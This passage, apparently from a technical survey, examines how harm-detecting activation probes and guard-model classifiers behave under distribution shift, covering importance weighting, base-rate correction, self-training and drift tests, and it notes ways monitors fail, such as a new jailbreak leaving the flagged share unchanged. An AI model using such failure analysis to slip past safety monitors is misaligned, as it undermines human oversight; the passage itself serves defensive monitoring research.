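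Leong's classifiers had far more features. The small fine-tuned models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, have 768-dimensional activations, while the guard models ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 have 3,584 and 4,096 dimensions. After a drift alarm, the system trains a logistic regression to distinguish 300 calibration examples from new traffic, and clips the resulting importance weights to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows how much weighting changed coverage, with the effective sample size in brackets.

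| Classifier | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.160 (88) | +0.390 (46) | +0.020 (206) |
| Text-Moderation | +0.020 (300) | +0.005 (300) | 0.000 (300) |
| Llama Guard | +0.020 (300) | +0.015 (300) | +0.100 (300) |
| ShieldGemma | +0.075 (300) | +0.005 (300) | +0.060 (300) |

For three of the four classifiers, the effective sample size was 300 out of 300 because the weighting had failed. The logistic regression separated the calibration examples from the target examples perfectly, so it gave every calibration example a near-zero probability of belonging to the target. Every weight was then raised to the floor of 0.1, and equal weights always give the maximum effective sample size, whether or not they are correct. The average weight would have shown the problem, since it was 0.1 and should have been near 1, or near 0.7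 without the correction for sample sizes.

The small gains in the collapsed rows come at least partly from the formula. Leong gave each new input a fixed weight of 1, ten times the weight of a calibration example. This raised the cut-off from the 90.3rd to the 93rd percentile of the calibration scores.

Leong then used PCA to reduce the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights, and measured coverage again on the public jailbreaks. Coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. The 0.690 is ShieldGemma's coverage without weights. The collapsed weights had already raised it to about 0.765, so PCA accounts for roughly 13 of the 20.5 points. The effective sample sizes fell to 20 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma. With only 20 effective examples, chance alone can easily move coverage by 7 points. The results also depended heavily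 on the number of dimensions, as ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 and both models' weights collapsed at 128.

A control experiment supports the idea that high dimension alone can distort the weights. Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's harmless reference examples into groups of 300 and 200, so the correct weight for every example was 1. The logistic regression still reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53, close to chance. It pushed 30% of the weights to the floor and cut the effective sample size to 147. DeBERTa has the same number of features, but its weights stayed almost equal in the same test. Leong did not run this control on the two guard models.

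The main experiment has a more serious flaw, which Leong acknowledges. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the shifted ones were harmful. If each prompt has one correct label, none of the target prompts could have occurred in the source, so the overlap condition fails. Telling the domains apart was the same task as telling harmful from harmless prompts, a distinction these classifiers' activations are meant to represent. At least part of the perfect separation therefore reflected a real difference between the domains, and no accurate set of weights existed. When the rate of harmful inputs changes, the weights should depend on the class instead.

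The gains in coverage are hard to interpret for the same reason. Harmless examples show how high harmless prompts can score, but not how low harmful prompts can score. Giving more weight to the harmless prompts that most resemble attacks probably loosens the cut-off, so more sets contain both labels. Such a set always covers the true label but doesn't help the service decide whether to block the message. Leong did not measure how often this happened. On the public jailbreaks, DeBERTa's weighted coverage reached 0.985, above its 0.91 before the shift, which is consistent with many sets containing both labels.

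Leong applied the weights only to the calibration scores and left the classifiers unchanged. This avoids the problem that Byrd and Lipton found, because a weighted percentile responds fully to its weights even when the training data are separable. The experiment therefore tests only a way of resetting a threshold, and provides no evidence on whether retraining a probe with density ratios would improve its ranking.

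## Label shift and changes in the rate of harmful inputs

Importance weighting by activations assumes that P(y|x) stays the same, which fails when harm becomes rarer or more common. Under label shift, only the class rates change, and developers can correct for this by weighting each harmful source example by π_T/π_S and each harmless one by (1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S), where π_S and π_T are the shares of source and target inputs that are harmful. For a probe, adding one constant to every score makes the same correction without retraining. The developer has to estimate π_T to set the constant, and when harm is rare, a small drift in how the probe scores harmless messages can ruin the estimate.

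### Balanced training sets and rare harm

Developers of safety classifiers create label shift on purpose. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 450 messages has about a two in three chance of containing no harmful ones. Developers therefore collect or write harmful examples until the two classes are roughly equal in size. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) recommend an even split to anyone who can choose the training data but doesn't know the future class rates. Their error bound grows with the ratios between target and source rates, and an even split keeps those ratios from becoming extreme.

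### The log-odds correction

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an activation x comes from a harmful message are

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [π / (1 − π)] · [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)],

where π is the base rate. Label shift changes only the first factor. The score s(x) of a logistic regression probe estimates the logarithm of these odds, also called the logit, so the corrected score is

s_T(x) = s_S(x) + log[π_T / (1 − π_T)] − log[π_S / (1 − π_S)].

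When the base rate of harmful messages falls from 50% to 1%, the correction to the probe's logit is log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. A message that the balanced probe scores at 99% then has a 50% chance of being harmful, and one scored at 90% has an 8% chance. At a base rate of 0.1%, the correction is −6.9.

Like centring, the log-odds correction moves the threshold without changing how the probe ranks messages. In the earlier example of a probe with class means of 0 and 4, centring lowered the threshold from 2 to 0.04 at a base rate of 1%, whereas the log-odds correction raises it from 2 to 3.15. In a million messages, this increase reduces false alarms from 22,500 to about 810, but it also reduces the number of harmful messages caught from 9,770 to about 8,030.

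The corrected threshold minimises the total number of errors, which is the right goal only if a missed harmful message is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the probe should flag anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, which at a base rate of 1% is the same as the original threshold. A developer who wants a fixed false positive rate needs no correction either, since label shift does not change that rate. The correction matters when a service uses the scores as probabilities, for example to weigh the cost of a human review.

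### Estimating the base rate from flags

Lipton and colleagues estimate the target's class rates with a method they call black box shift estimation, which needs only the classifier's predictions. A fixed classifier's prediction ŷ depends on the true class only through x, so label shift leaves P(ŷ|y) unchanged. The share of target inputs that receive prediction i is therefore

P_T(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P_S(ŷ = i | y = j) P_T(y = j).

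Under label shift, the rate of each predicted class in the target is P_T(ŷ) = Σ_y P_S(ŷ|y) P_T(y). The developer measures P_T(ŷ) on unlabelled traffic and P_S(ŷ|y) on held-out source examples, then solves these linear equations for the target's class rates, P_T(y). The solution is unique only if the matrix of P_S(ŷ|y) is invertible. The source must also contain every class that occurs in the target.

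For a probe with two classes, let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and FPR the false positive rate. The flagged share F is TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π), so

π = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose a probe has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 on source data, and it flags 5.85% of live traffic. The estimated base rate is (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%, less than a fifth of the flagged share.

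### Expectation maximisation and calibrated scores

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a different approach in 2002, which uses the probabilities instead of only the flags. Their method, a form of expectation maximisation (EM), works as follows:

1. Start with the source base rate as the guess for π_T.
2. Apply the log-odds correction for this guess to every target score.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new guess.
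4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

If label shift holds and the source probabilities are correct, EM finds the base rate that makes the unlabelled inputs most likely. In the example above, if half of the source data is harmful, a flagged source input has a 94.7% chance of being harmful and an unflagged one has a 9.5% chance. With 5.85% of the traffic flagged, the estimated base rate starts at 50%, falls to 14.5%, 6.1%, 3.8% and 2.8%, and converges to 1%.

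The EM estimate depends heavily on whether the probe is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the inputs it gives an 80% probability of being harmful are in fact harmful. If the probe is overconfident, with logits twice as large as they should be, EM treats nearly every flag as correct and estimates a base rate of 5.6%. If the logits are half as large as they should be, the estimate falls to zero. Black box shift estimation gives 1% in both cases, because scaling the logits doesn't change which inputs are flagged.

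Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them poorly calibrated. Even the best models had an average expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Several models were overconfident, giving most of their predictions a confidence above 90%.

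Jailbreaks can change the direction of the calibration error. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. That F1 score implies an accuracy of at least 87%, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of the calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. A calibration fitted on ordinary prompts would therefore be wrong during an attack.

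Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples, worked best for responses. For prompts, contextual calibration worked better and needs no labels. It measures how strongly the model favours "unsafe" when the input has no content, and subtracts that amount from every logit. For a two-class model, this has the same form as the log-odds correction, but the constant reflects the model's bias and gives no information about the target's base rate.

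### What a small drift does to the estimate

Suppose the base rate is still 1%, but the probe's FPR on live traffic has drifted from 0.05 to 0.06. The probe now flags 6.84% of messages, and the formula, which still uses an FPR of 0.05, gives an estimated base rate of 2.2%. The table shows the effect of the same drift at other base rates, with a TPR of 0.90.

| True base rate | Share flagged after the drift | Estimated base rate |
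|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 6.84% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 6.08% | 1.3% |

When harmful inputs are rare, a rise of one percentage point in the FPR adds about 1.2 percentage points to their estimated rate, however small the true rate is. If the FPR instead falls to 0.04, the estimate at a true rate of 1% is −0.2%. Rounding this up to zero makes the log-odds correction minus infinity, so the probe flags nothing.

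Real drift can be much larger. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, an intended FPR of 5% rose to 12% to 26% on real users' prompts. With a TPR of 0.90 and a true base rate of 1%, the formula would give base rate estimates of 9% to 25%. Updates to the monitored model can cause a similar problem. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), newly trained probes separated the classes about as well after an update as before, but the old probes' thresholds no longer gave the intended FPR.

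Drift in the harmful messages can hide an attack. If a new jailbreak doubles the base rate to 2% and halves the TPR to 0.45, the probe flags 5.8% of traffic, almost the same as before, and the estimated base rate is 0.9%.

Even without drift, the developer needs many labelled harmless examples. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[Var(F) + π² Var(TPR) + (1 − π)² Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)²,

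and the last term in the numerator dominates when π is small. If the developer measures an FPR of 0.05 on 1,000 harmless examples, the estimated base rate has a standard error of 0.8 points. A true rate of 1% could then easily appear as anything from zero to 2.6%, no matter how much unlabelled traffic the developer collects. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 65,000 harmless examples.

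A stricter threshold for counting flags makes the estimated base rate less sensitive to drift in the FPR. If the TPR is 0.50 and the FPR is 0.001, a one-fifth rise in the FPR increases the estimate from 1% to only 1.04%. The log-odds correction is also less sensitive than the estimate itself. Estimating a 1% base rate as 2.2% changes the constant from −4.6 to −3.8. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, this lowers the threshold by 0.2 standard deviations and roughly doubles false alarms, from 810 to about 1,560. The estimate can therefore be accurate enough to set a threshold even when it is too inaccurate to show whether harmful use has doubled.

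### Measuring harmful content on social media

Pinterest avoids part of this problem by labelling a sample of the target data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day what share of views goes to content that violates its policies. The system draws a random sample that favours widely viewed content with high risk scores, has a language model label it, and reweights the results to undo the sampling bias. Favouring high risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

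The language model also makes mistakes, so the measured rate follows the same formula as the flagged share. If the true rate is 0.1%, and the model catches 90% of violations and mislabels 0.1% of acceptable content as violating, the measured rate is 0.19%. About half of the apparent violations are then false. Missed violations affect the measured rate much less. If the model caught 50% of violations instead of 90%, the measured rate would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to minimise false positives, as long as the model catches enough violations.

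They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's disagreement with human reviewers is large enough to look like a real trend. Human reviewers measure the error rates by checking a random part of the daily sample. This avoids assuming that the error rates have stayed the same since training, but it requires a continuing supply of labels.

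Without new labels, the estimated rate of harmful inputs can depend more on the assumed kind of shift than on the data. Wu and Resnick (2024, *Calibrate-Extrapolate*) compared two assumptions in simulations. The first is label shift, where the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The second is that the calibration curve stays the same, so a given score always implies the same probability of harm, as it might under covariate shift.

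| What stayed fixed in the simulation | Classifier | True rate | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming a fixed calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Both methods worked when their assumption held. When it did not, the errors were smaller with a strong classifier, but a weak one gave estimates that were off by as much as 65 points.

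Wu and Resnick estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. They used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and calibrated it on about 3,460 comments from August 2021 that crowdworkers had labelled. The choice between assuming label shift and assuming a fixed calibration curve affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit under label shift and more toxic under a fixed calibration curve.

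In May 2022, an unannounced change to Perspective API lowered many of its scores. The researchers fitted a new calibration curve for the changed version, but the estimates that assumed label shift still dropped sharply. The estimates that assumed a fixed curve barely moved, which is more plausible because users are unlikely to have become much less toxic that same week. Wu and Resnick suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier and preferring the assumption under which the two classifiers agree. This check needs no new target labels. Two safety probes trained on the same data would be a weak version of it because they could share the same errors.

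### Adaptation methods under changing class rates

Most early benchmarks for domain adaptation kept the class rates nearly constant, which hid a weakness of many methods. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target domains, which they created from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including one of toxic comments. In every pair, the inputs within each class differed naturally between the two domains, and in most pairs the researchers also deliberately changed the target's class rates.

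The methods often beat an unadapted classifier when the class rates in the two domains were similar, but nearly all of them did worse than it when the rates differed greatly. The lower bound for unequal class rates predicts this failure for methods that align the two domains, but self-training and methods that recompute a network's normalisation statistics also failed.

Garg and colleagues recovered much of the loss with two additional steps:

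- **Resampling:** Balance the source classes, then use the classifier's predictions to draw a roughly balanced sample of the target, and update these predictions after each pass through the data.
- **Reweighting:** After training, estimate the target's class rates and multiply the predicted probabilities by them. This is the log-odds correction for many classes.

Together, the steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class rates changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the rates stayed the same. On text, reweighting an ordinary source classifier without adaptation worked best overall. This is encouraging for probes, because reweighting takes little compute and doesn't change the monitored model.

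Resampling is less promising when harm is rare. In the first worked example, where one message in 1,000 was harmful, only 7% of the probe's flags were correct. If those flags were used to balance the target sample, 93% of the half labeled harmful would be harmless. RLSbench also predates most work on activation probes, and its text experiments used a small fine-tuned language model.

### Recent tests and the value of a few labels

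EM without labels helped a little in later experiments where only the class rates changed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) resampled a labelled hate speech dataset to change its class rates while keeping the distribution within each class fixed. It tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. EM alone lowered Jev's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254. Calibrating Jev on labelled source examples before running EM lowered the error to 0.071. Contextual calibration made the results worse on this dataset, unlike in the tests of guard models.

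EM increased error when the classes themselves also differed. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, transferred emotion classifiers between three text collections with known class rates. They measured excess Brier error, the increase in mean squared error over a classifier trained on the target. A log-odds correction using the known rates cut this from 0.112 to 0.055 and helped in 28 of 30 cases. EM had to estimate the rates and raised the excess error to 0.122, so the harm came from the estimates rather than the correction itself. Calibrating on source data first did not help. The transferred classifiers had also lost about 55% of their ability to separate the classes, which no change of base rate can restore.

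A few labelled target examples can help more than EM. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used Jev to detect alignment failures in AI systems, such as deception, across many benchmarks. With EM, the median F1 score was 0.571 when the assumed source base rate was 50% and 0.690 when it was 34%. With the best possible thresholds, the median was 0.849. Ten labelled examples per benchmark closed most of the gap between the default threshold and the best one.

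*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a linear probe that predicts whether a model watching a video has seen enough to answer a question. The probe's training data were balanced, but in seven of twelve test sets the base rate was between 13% and 29%. In these seven, choosing a new threshold from eight labelled videos closed 93% of the gap in accuracy between the old threshold and the best one. In the other five, where the base rate was still 50%, the same procedure reduced accuracy because the old threshold was already nearly optimal and eight labels gave a noisy estimate.

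Label shift cannot fully explain the gains, though the paper attributes them entirely to the base rate. In one set, the old threshold marked over 99% of the examples as "ready". A lower base rate alone should have reduced the share of positive predictions, so the scores within the classes must have changed too. Under label shift alone, the flagged share always stays between the source's FPR and TPR. If the share falls outside that range by more than chance would explain, a developer can tell without any labels that the log-odds correction is not enough.

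## Self-training, optimal transport and adversarial alignment

A log-odds correction cannot help a probe whose class direction has rotated. Self-training, optimal transport and domain-adversarial training can change the probe's weights w as well as its bias b. Some of the best-known versions of these methods retrain a whole neural network, but a probe developer who leaves the monitored model unchanged can adjust only w and b.

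### Self-training under gradual drift

In self-training, the developer runs the probe on unlabelled target activations, treats its predictions as labels (pseudo-labels), and refits the probe on them. Many versions keep only the confident predictions.

Suppose harmful and harmless activations form two round clusters of equal size on opposite sides of the origin, each centred three standard deviations from it. The probe's weights point from the harmless mean to the harmful mean. If both clusters rotate by 120° around the origin, the old probe is wrong on 93% of inputs. Refitting it on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, raises the error to 99.9%, because the new probe separates the clusters well but swaps their labels. If the same rotation happens in four steps of 30° and the developer refits the probe after each, the pseudo-labels are 99.5% correct at each step, and the final error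 is about 0.1%.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested this on three datasets in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. The first contains artificial Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, which they classified with penalised logistic regression, as in a typical probe. The others are handwritten digits rotated by up to 60° and school portraits from 1905 to 1973, labelled by gender.

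| Unlabelled data used for self-training | Gaussian classes | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| All periods pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Each period in turn | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The penalty is needed because the old probe already agrees with all of its own labels. Without it, training can reduce the loss to almost zero by multiplying the weights by a large number, which changes no prediction. Using the probe's probabilities as labels has a similar flaw, because the old probe already minimises the resulting loss. On the Gaussian data, accuracy was 99.3% with a penalty and yes-or-no labels, 84.6% without the penalty and 90.5% with probabilities as labels.

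Small steps do not remove all the risk. Kumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that at least doubles with each refit, and construct a case in which the error grows exponentially. Each input also has to change only a little at each step. When they replaced a growing share of upright digits with fully rotated ones, self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as adapting directly to the target. A new jailbreak resembles this kind of drift if its messages look unfamiliar from the first day and only their number grows. Updating the monitored model is also an abrupt change, with no intermediate activations to learn from.

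### Self-training with rare positives

Kumar and colleagues assume in their theory that class rates stay constant. The probe described earlier has scores that average 0 for harmless messages and 4 for harmful ones, and a threshold of 2 from balanced training data. If 1% of target messages are harmful, 70% of the messages it flags are harmless.

The effect of these wrong labels depends on how the developer refits the probe. One simple rule is to set the threshold midway between the mean scores of the flagged and unflagged messages. The false alarms pull down the flagged mean, so the first refit lowers the threshold to 1.4. Further refits lower it to about 0.1, where the probe flags 46% of harmless messages.

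Logistic regression with a mild penalty moves the threshold the other way. Its probabilities change gradually around the threshold, and far more messages lie just below it than just above it. The refit has to keep the average probability equal to the flagged share, so it raises the threshold. Repeated refits stop raising it only at a dip in the distribution of scores. In this example, a dip between the two classes exists only if at least 1.3% of messages are harmful. At 1%, the harmful messages' scores merge into the tail of the harmless ones, and the threshold rises until the probe flags almost nothing.

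Keeping only confident predictions makes the labels more accurate. If the developer counts a message as harmful only when the balanced probe gives it a probability of at least 99%, the share of correct labels among these messages rises from 30% to 91%. But the probe already recognises these messages as harmful, so refitting on them teaches it little about jailbreaks that score low. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that starts from confident examples balanced across classes and gradually adds more. When harm is rare, a balanced selection soon runs out of real positives. The paper also notes that there is no labelled validation set for choosing which version of the model to keep, and a probe developer has the same problem.

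Pseudo-labels from probes can be inaccurate even without a change of domain. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs of responses to predict which response people prefer, in order to create training data for a small language model. The probe's accuracy on three datasets was 57.7%, 75.3% and 62.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Transfer to a new domain makes pseudo-labels even less accurate. The hallucination classifiers of Vaddi and Vaddi had a mean AUROC of 0.563 across domains. If the two classes were equally common and their scores were normally distributed with equal spread, about 45% of pseudo-labels would be wrong even with the best threshold. Labelling more traffic would not average out these errors, because they come from the old probe's decision boundary.

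When positives are rare, collecting a few real ones may be a better use of effort. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that very few positives can be enough to train a useful probe if negatives are plentiful. Its evidence includes spam detection, a simple concept for a modern language model, so the result may not extend to subtler kinds of harm. The researchers also used a language model to write more positives, but some were very similar to one another.

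### Entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation adjusts a classifier to make its predictions on unlabelled data more confident. For a probe that gives a message the probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = ½ and zero at 0 or 1. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, applied this to image networks. Their method, TENT, recomputes the means and standard deviations in the network's normalisation layers on each target batch, then adjusts the scales and shifts of those layers to reduce the average entropy. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. On corrupted ImageNet images, TENT reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recomputing the statistics alone.

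A linear probe has no normalization layers. Those in the language model usually compute their statistics separately for each token, so they have no stored averages to update, and changing their scales would change the monitored model. Only the probe's weights w and bias b are left to adapt, and changing them can reduce entropy in two useless ways. Multiplying both by 100 pushes nearly every probability close to 0 or 1 without changing any decision. If the developer fixes the length of w to prevent this, lowering b far enough makes the probe call every message safe with near certainty.

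With w fixed, the average entropy is roughly proportional to the density of messages at the threshold. Minimising it therefore moves the threshold towards a dip in that density, as self-training does. When harm is too rare to create a dip, the threshold moves away from all the data. SHOT, a related method for image networks, adds a term that favours diverse predictions. With two classes, this term is largest when the average probability is one half, so it would push a probe towards flagging about half of the traffic.

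The TENT paper tested updating only the network's last layer, which is the closest it comes to adapting a probe. Accuracy could improve at first but then fell with further training. On one difficult shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the full method also raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport moves the labelled source activations onto the target activations at the lowest total cost. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, use the squared distance as the cost. The method chooses a coupling, a table of non-negative numbers γᵢⱼ that give the amount of weight moving from source activation xᵢ to target activation zⱼ. It minimises

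Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − zⱼ‖²

while requiring that each row adds up to the source example's weight aᵢ and each column to the target example's weight. Each source activation then moves to the weighted average of its destinations,

x̂ᵢ = (1/aᵢ) Σⱼ γᵢⱼ zⱼ,

and keeps its label. The developer trains the probe on these mapped activations. With a squared-distance cost, the method exactly recovers an offset, or a stretch along perpendicular axes, if the target consists of the transformed source examples.

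This guarantee does not cover rotations. In a test with two interlocking crescents of points, a 30° rotation produced an error of 24% without adaptation and 6.5% with optimal transport. At 90°, the error was 83% without adaptation and 51% with optimal transport.

Standard optimal transport must move all of the source weight onto target examples, which produces wrong labels when the base rate changes. If half of the source is harmful but only 1% of the target is, harmful source examples carry a weight of 0.5, and harmful target messages can receive only 0.01. At least 98% of the harmful source weight must therefore go to harmless target messages, along with the label "harmful". In one dimension, the optimal coupling preserves order, so a threshold at the source median moves to the target median. In the example with mean scores of 0 and 4, the probe then flags 49.5% of harmless messages.

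Courty and colleagues add a penalty for sending source examples of different classes to the same target example. They state that this version assumes the same class rates in the source and target, although small differences do no serious harm. A developer could set the total weight of harmful source examples to an estimate of the target's base rate. But if drift in false positives turned a true rate of 1% into an estimate of 2.2%, as in the earlier example, more than half of the harmful weight would still go to harmless messages.

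Even with the right weights, the matching with the smallest total distance may pair harmful examples with harmless ones, because topic and format can dominate the distances between activations. *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) addresses part of this problem by choosing the coupling and the classifier together, so that labels also affect the matching. The target labels are the classifier's own predictions, so the method is circular in the same way as self-training.

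Recent work on language models has used optimal transport to assign pseudo-labels rather than to move activations between domains. Lee and colleagues include one such method, the hallucination detector TSV (2025), among their baselines. They cross-validate within each dataset, so their comparison does not test transport between domains.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training learns features that help to predict the label but do not reveal which domain an input came from. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train a feature extractor F, a label predictor h and a domain classifier g on

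min over F, h and max over g of: L_label(h, F) − λ L_domain(g, F).

The label loss uses only source examples, while the domain loss uses both domains. The classifier g learns to tell the domains apart, and F learns to make that harder. A gradient reversal layer implements this by passing features to g unchanged and flipping the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. On two crescents rotated by 35°, a small network trained this way classified every source and target point correctly.

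The effectiveness of adversarial alignment depends on learning the feature extractor F. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports some gains from adversarial training of DistilBERT, a small language model, on sentiment and rumour detection, but this training changed the model's own representations. A probe developer can learn only a map on top of fixed activations.

Suppose that map is linear, F(x) = Ax, and g is a logistic regression. Let d be the difference between the two domains' mean activations. The best g does no better than chance exactly when the mapped means coincide, so that Ad = 0. A label predictor with weights v on top of the map is a linear probe with weights w = Aᵀv, and therefore

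w·d = vᵀAd = 0.

If λ is large enough to enforce this, adversarial training reduces to fitting an ordinary probe that must have the same average score in both domains. Centring each domain also equalises the average scores, but still lets the probe use direction d. Preventing the probe from using d is worthwhile only if variation along d also causes errors within the target domain, as variation in prompt length might.

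Linear erasure gives the same result in one step. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes LEACE as a closed-form method that removes all linearly encoded information about a concept with as little distortion as possible. For a label with two values, such as source and target, it removes a single direction, as *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains. *Caught in the Act* (2025), a study of deception probes, instead repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out its direction. Each extra direction removed can also remove some of the class signal. Erasing more than differences in means seems riskier still, since every quadratic method in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) backfired, while LEACE was reliable.

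Erasing even one direction is risky when the base rate differs between domains. If only the base rate differs, the difference between the domain means is d = (π_T − π_S)δ, where π_T and π_S are the target and source base rates and δ is the difference between the class means. Erasing d then removes the class direction itself, which left the hallucination probes at chance. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample shows that alignment can also fail when base rates are equal.

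In practice, harm probes can also pick up domain. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two harm probes on a pair of harmless text collections. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792. The early-layer probe scored 0.643 and 0.866 on the same comparisons, so it detected a prompt's source better than its harmfulness.

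Ying and colleagues tested LEACE on language model activations by erasing the true-or-false signal of one dataset. New probes for that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.5, while probes trained and tested on each of the other datasets were almost unaffected. This confirms that erasure can be selective, but it does not show whether removing a domain direction helps a probe transfer, because they erased a truth label rather than a source-or-target label.

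### Adapting continually

Methods that learn from their own predictions can accumulate errors over a long deployment. Re-estimating a mean, or a covariance for CORAL, at test time avoids this feedback because the estimate does not depend on the probe's output. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a language model training on its own majority answers tended to collapse, because the training rewarded agreement even when the answers were wrong. Labels from a fixed earlier version of the model kept training stable and gave comparable performance. Fixed labels would also stop the feedback for a probe, but the probe could then no longer follow gradual drift.

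Occasional real labels can also limit the damage. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) adapted image classifiers to a stream of unfamiliar images in batches of 64. By choosing when to request labels, they got an error of 57.2% with at most one label for every two batches, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used one label per batch.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2025) describes a monitor meant to detect, without target labels, when an adapting classifier has become too inaccurate. The monitor measures how often the classifier is uncertain on target inputs and subtracts the share of source inputs on which it was uncertain but correct. It uses statistical bounds to turn the difference into a cautious estimate of the error rate, and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds the source error by more than a set tolerance. After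 each update, the monitor recalibrates its uncertainty cut-off on 1,000 labelled source examples, because methods like TENT make a classifier more confident over time.

In tests on images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps of a severe shift and raised none when there was no shift. It also detected when TENT had made a network assign every image to one class. The estimate was too loose for methods that adapt only the last layer, the closest case to a probe, until Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with distance to the nearest class prototype. The guarantee also requires uncertainty to remain a good enough sign of error, which a developer cannot verify without target labels.

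Monitoring the error rate can also miss a failed probe when harm is rare. Schirmer and colleagues usually allowed the error rate to rise by five percentage points. If 1% of messages are harmful, a probe that labels everything safe has an error rate of only 1%, so even a monitor with access to the true labels would not raise an alarm. Running each updated probe on a fixed set of labelled harmful prompts would reveal this failure, but not one limited to new kinds of harm. Whoever sends the unlabelled traffic can also influence any system that learns from it.

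## Detecting drift and choosing a remedy

Before adapting a probe, a developer has to notice that the traffic has changed and then choose a method with no target labels to test it on. Statistical tests detect change fairly well, but they do not show which remedy will work. A few hundred target labels can be more useful for choosing a remedy than any label-free rule.

### Tests on scores and on activations

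A two-sample test measures how much two sets of data differ and compares the result with what chance would produce. For a probe, one set is a reference sample from a period when the probe worked, and the other is a window of recent traffic.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on single numbers, such as probe scores. Let F_ref(s) be the share of reference scores at or below s, and F_new(s) the same share for recent scores. The test computes the largest gap between the two:

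D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|.

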